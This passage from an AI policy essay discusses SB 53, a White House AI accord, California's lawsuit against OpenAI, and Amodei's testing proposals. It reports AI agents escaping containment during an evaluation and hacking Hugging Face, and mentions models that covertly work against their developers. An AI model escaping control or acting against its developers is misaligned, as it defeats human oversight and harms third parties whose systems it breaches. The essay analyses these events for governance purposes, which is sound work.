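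These rules protect people who report a problem, which is different from refusing to approve a release. However, California's general labor law prohibits employers from retaliating against an employee who refuses to take part in breaking a state or federal law. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own framework, so an officer who refused to sign off on a release that broke the framework could have a good case. The case would probably not be good if the officer refused only because they believed the tests needed another week. New York's labor law has a similar protection.

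Developers who want to protect their safety officers could therefore write the safeguard into their frameworks. If Anthropic's policy stated that no model could launch without the RSO's approval, launching one anyway would break state law as well as company policy.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), it commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei says the accord also advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

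The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signers left open turning it into legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

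A voluntary promise can still have legal effects. If a company told customers that it followed the accord and then skipped the audits, a state attorney general could argue that it had deceived them.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California made an argument of this kind on November 16, 2026, when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and put rapid development ahead of safety. The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53.

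SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for the case because it generally counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers this gap a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but, after the hack, asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

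California wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI had told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had publicly disclosed 27. If the court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far larger if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI misled, but the court orders probably matter more either way.

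OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He told Boone that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The suit mainly concerns how OpenAI contained and monitored its agents, not whether it cut tests short before a launch. It could still affect capability evaluations, because the agents escaped during one. The complaint criticizes OpenAI for removing protections from models during experiments, but testers often need a model that rarely refuses. A court order banning such models would weaken evaluations. An order requiring better isolation would be safer, although building it could take time that testers need before a launch.

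Other cases raise the question of speed. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June, and its Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI* accuses them of putting speed to market ahead of user safety. That case and suits by other states are about harm to ChatGPT's users. In November, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and two other groups asked a California court for an injunction against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The groups argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from their models.

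SB 53 remains largely untested, and California does not appear to have announced a penalty under it against any developer. In September the Midas Project said OpenAI had released its latest models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

### Amodei's proposals

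Amodei's November essay outlines federal legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. The first three are the most relevant to capability evaluations.

He had already argued for mandatory testing in June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports his view that frontier models should undergo rigorous testing and auditing, as cars, airplanes and drugs do, and that the release of a model that did not meet high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed". This would be an outside veto, which none of the three laws in the table provides before a launch.

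Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers test their models, publish summaries of the results, issue regular risk reports and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, as it promised in September. A law could require every leading developer to admit them, so that a company could not end the arrangement when a launch was running late.

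Embedded evaluators would be most useful against deadline pressure if they had specific promises to check. In its principles for such programs, Apollo Research proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. The proposal concerns claims about models that covertly work against their developers, but the same method would suit a claim such as "we tested the final checkpoint for 14 days".

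Amodei also wants federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed, and he opposes letting compliance shield companies from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points. He considers liability vital but insufficient because "the incentives do not line up." He disagrees more deeply with Amodei about whether careful work can make the risks very small. He accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

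Dave Karpf (2026) had objected to Amodei's September essay on different grounds. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the AI race. A company in the lead has an interest in rules that slow everyone down. That is a good reason to have someone else write the detailed rules, but it doesn't make mandatory testing a bad idea.

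Federal law could also weaken the existing rules. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) describes a White House proposal, not yet enacted as of July, that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. If Congress passed a similar law without testing duties, developers could lose their only binding US obligations to follow their own frameworks.

### Rules that age badly

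Any law that names particular tests will soon be out of date. Krywko (2026) explains in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods auditors use to evaluate them. Developers could be running old tests that every model passes just to comply with the law, which would leave less time for useful ones.

Most of the five safeguards would stay useful longer in a statute than rules that specify particular tests, because they govern how testing happens and leave the choice of tests open. For example, a rule that developers must file their plan before testing would make as much sense in 2030 as it does now. A law could also require records of staff time, attempts and token budgets to discourage developers from leaving a model idle during its testing period.

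A legal minimum may also become the normal amount of testing, since a company's lawyers can point to it as proof that the company was careful. Amodei's position on liability helps here, because a court could still decide that a developer should have kept testing if it stopped on day 28 while its testers were finding serious problems.

### Who escapes the law

SB 53's main duties don't apply to companies with revenue below $500 million, however capable their models are. Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden of compliance. A small company could also build on a powerful open-weight model and produce something dangerous at low cost. A threshold based on measured capability would fit better than one based on revenue, but someone would have to test a small company's model to find out whether it was exempt.

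Rules that apply at release also don't cover models that stay inside a company, though California's summaries of internal risks partly fill this gap. The EU can fine foreign developers that sell there, but a developer that finds the rules too slow can launch elsewhere first. Europeans would then get a better-tested model later, while everyone else used the version that launched on schedule.

### Enough people to check

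A testing rule has little effect if nobody checks compliance. The EU's AI Office had roughly 125 staff in 2025, and many of them did not work on model safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar problem in OpenAI's proposed framework. The framework details how federal law would override state laws, but most of the measurement methods, thresholds and assessor organizations it needs do not exist yet.

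Governments also compete with AI companies for the people who could build these safeguards. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined the California agency that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

Lawyers can't fully make up for missing experts. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If a state with subpoena power has trouble getting a list of incidents, a small regulator would struggle to find out why a team dropped a test in the week before a launch.

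Checking that a developer met a minimum testing period takes much less expertise than judging the quality of its tests. The developer could file a hash when testing starts, another when the model ships, and a log of the attempts in between. An inspector with no background in biology could compare the dates and see whether testing had continued throughout. Judging quality would still require specialists, but a small regulator could reserve them for models close to a capability threshold.
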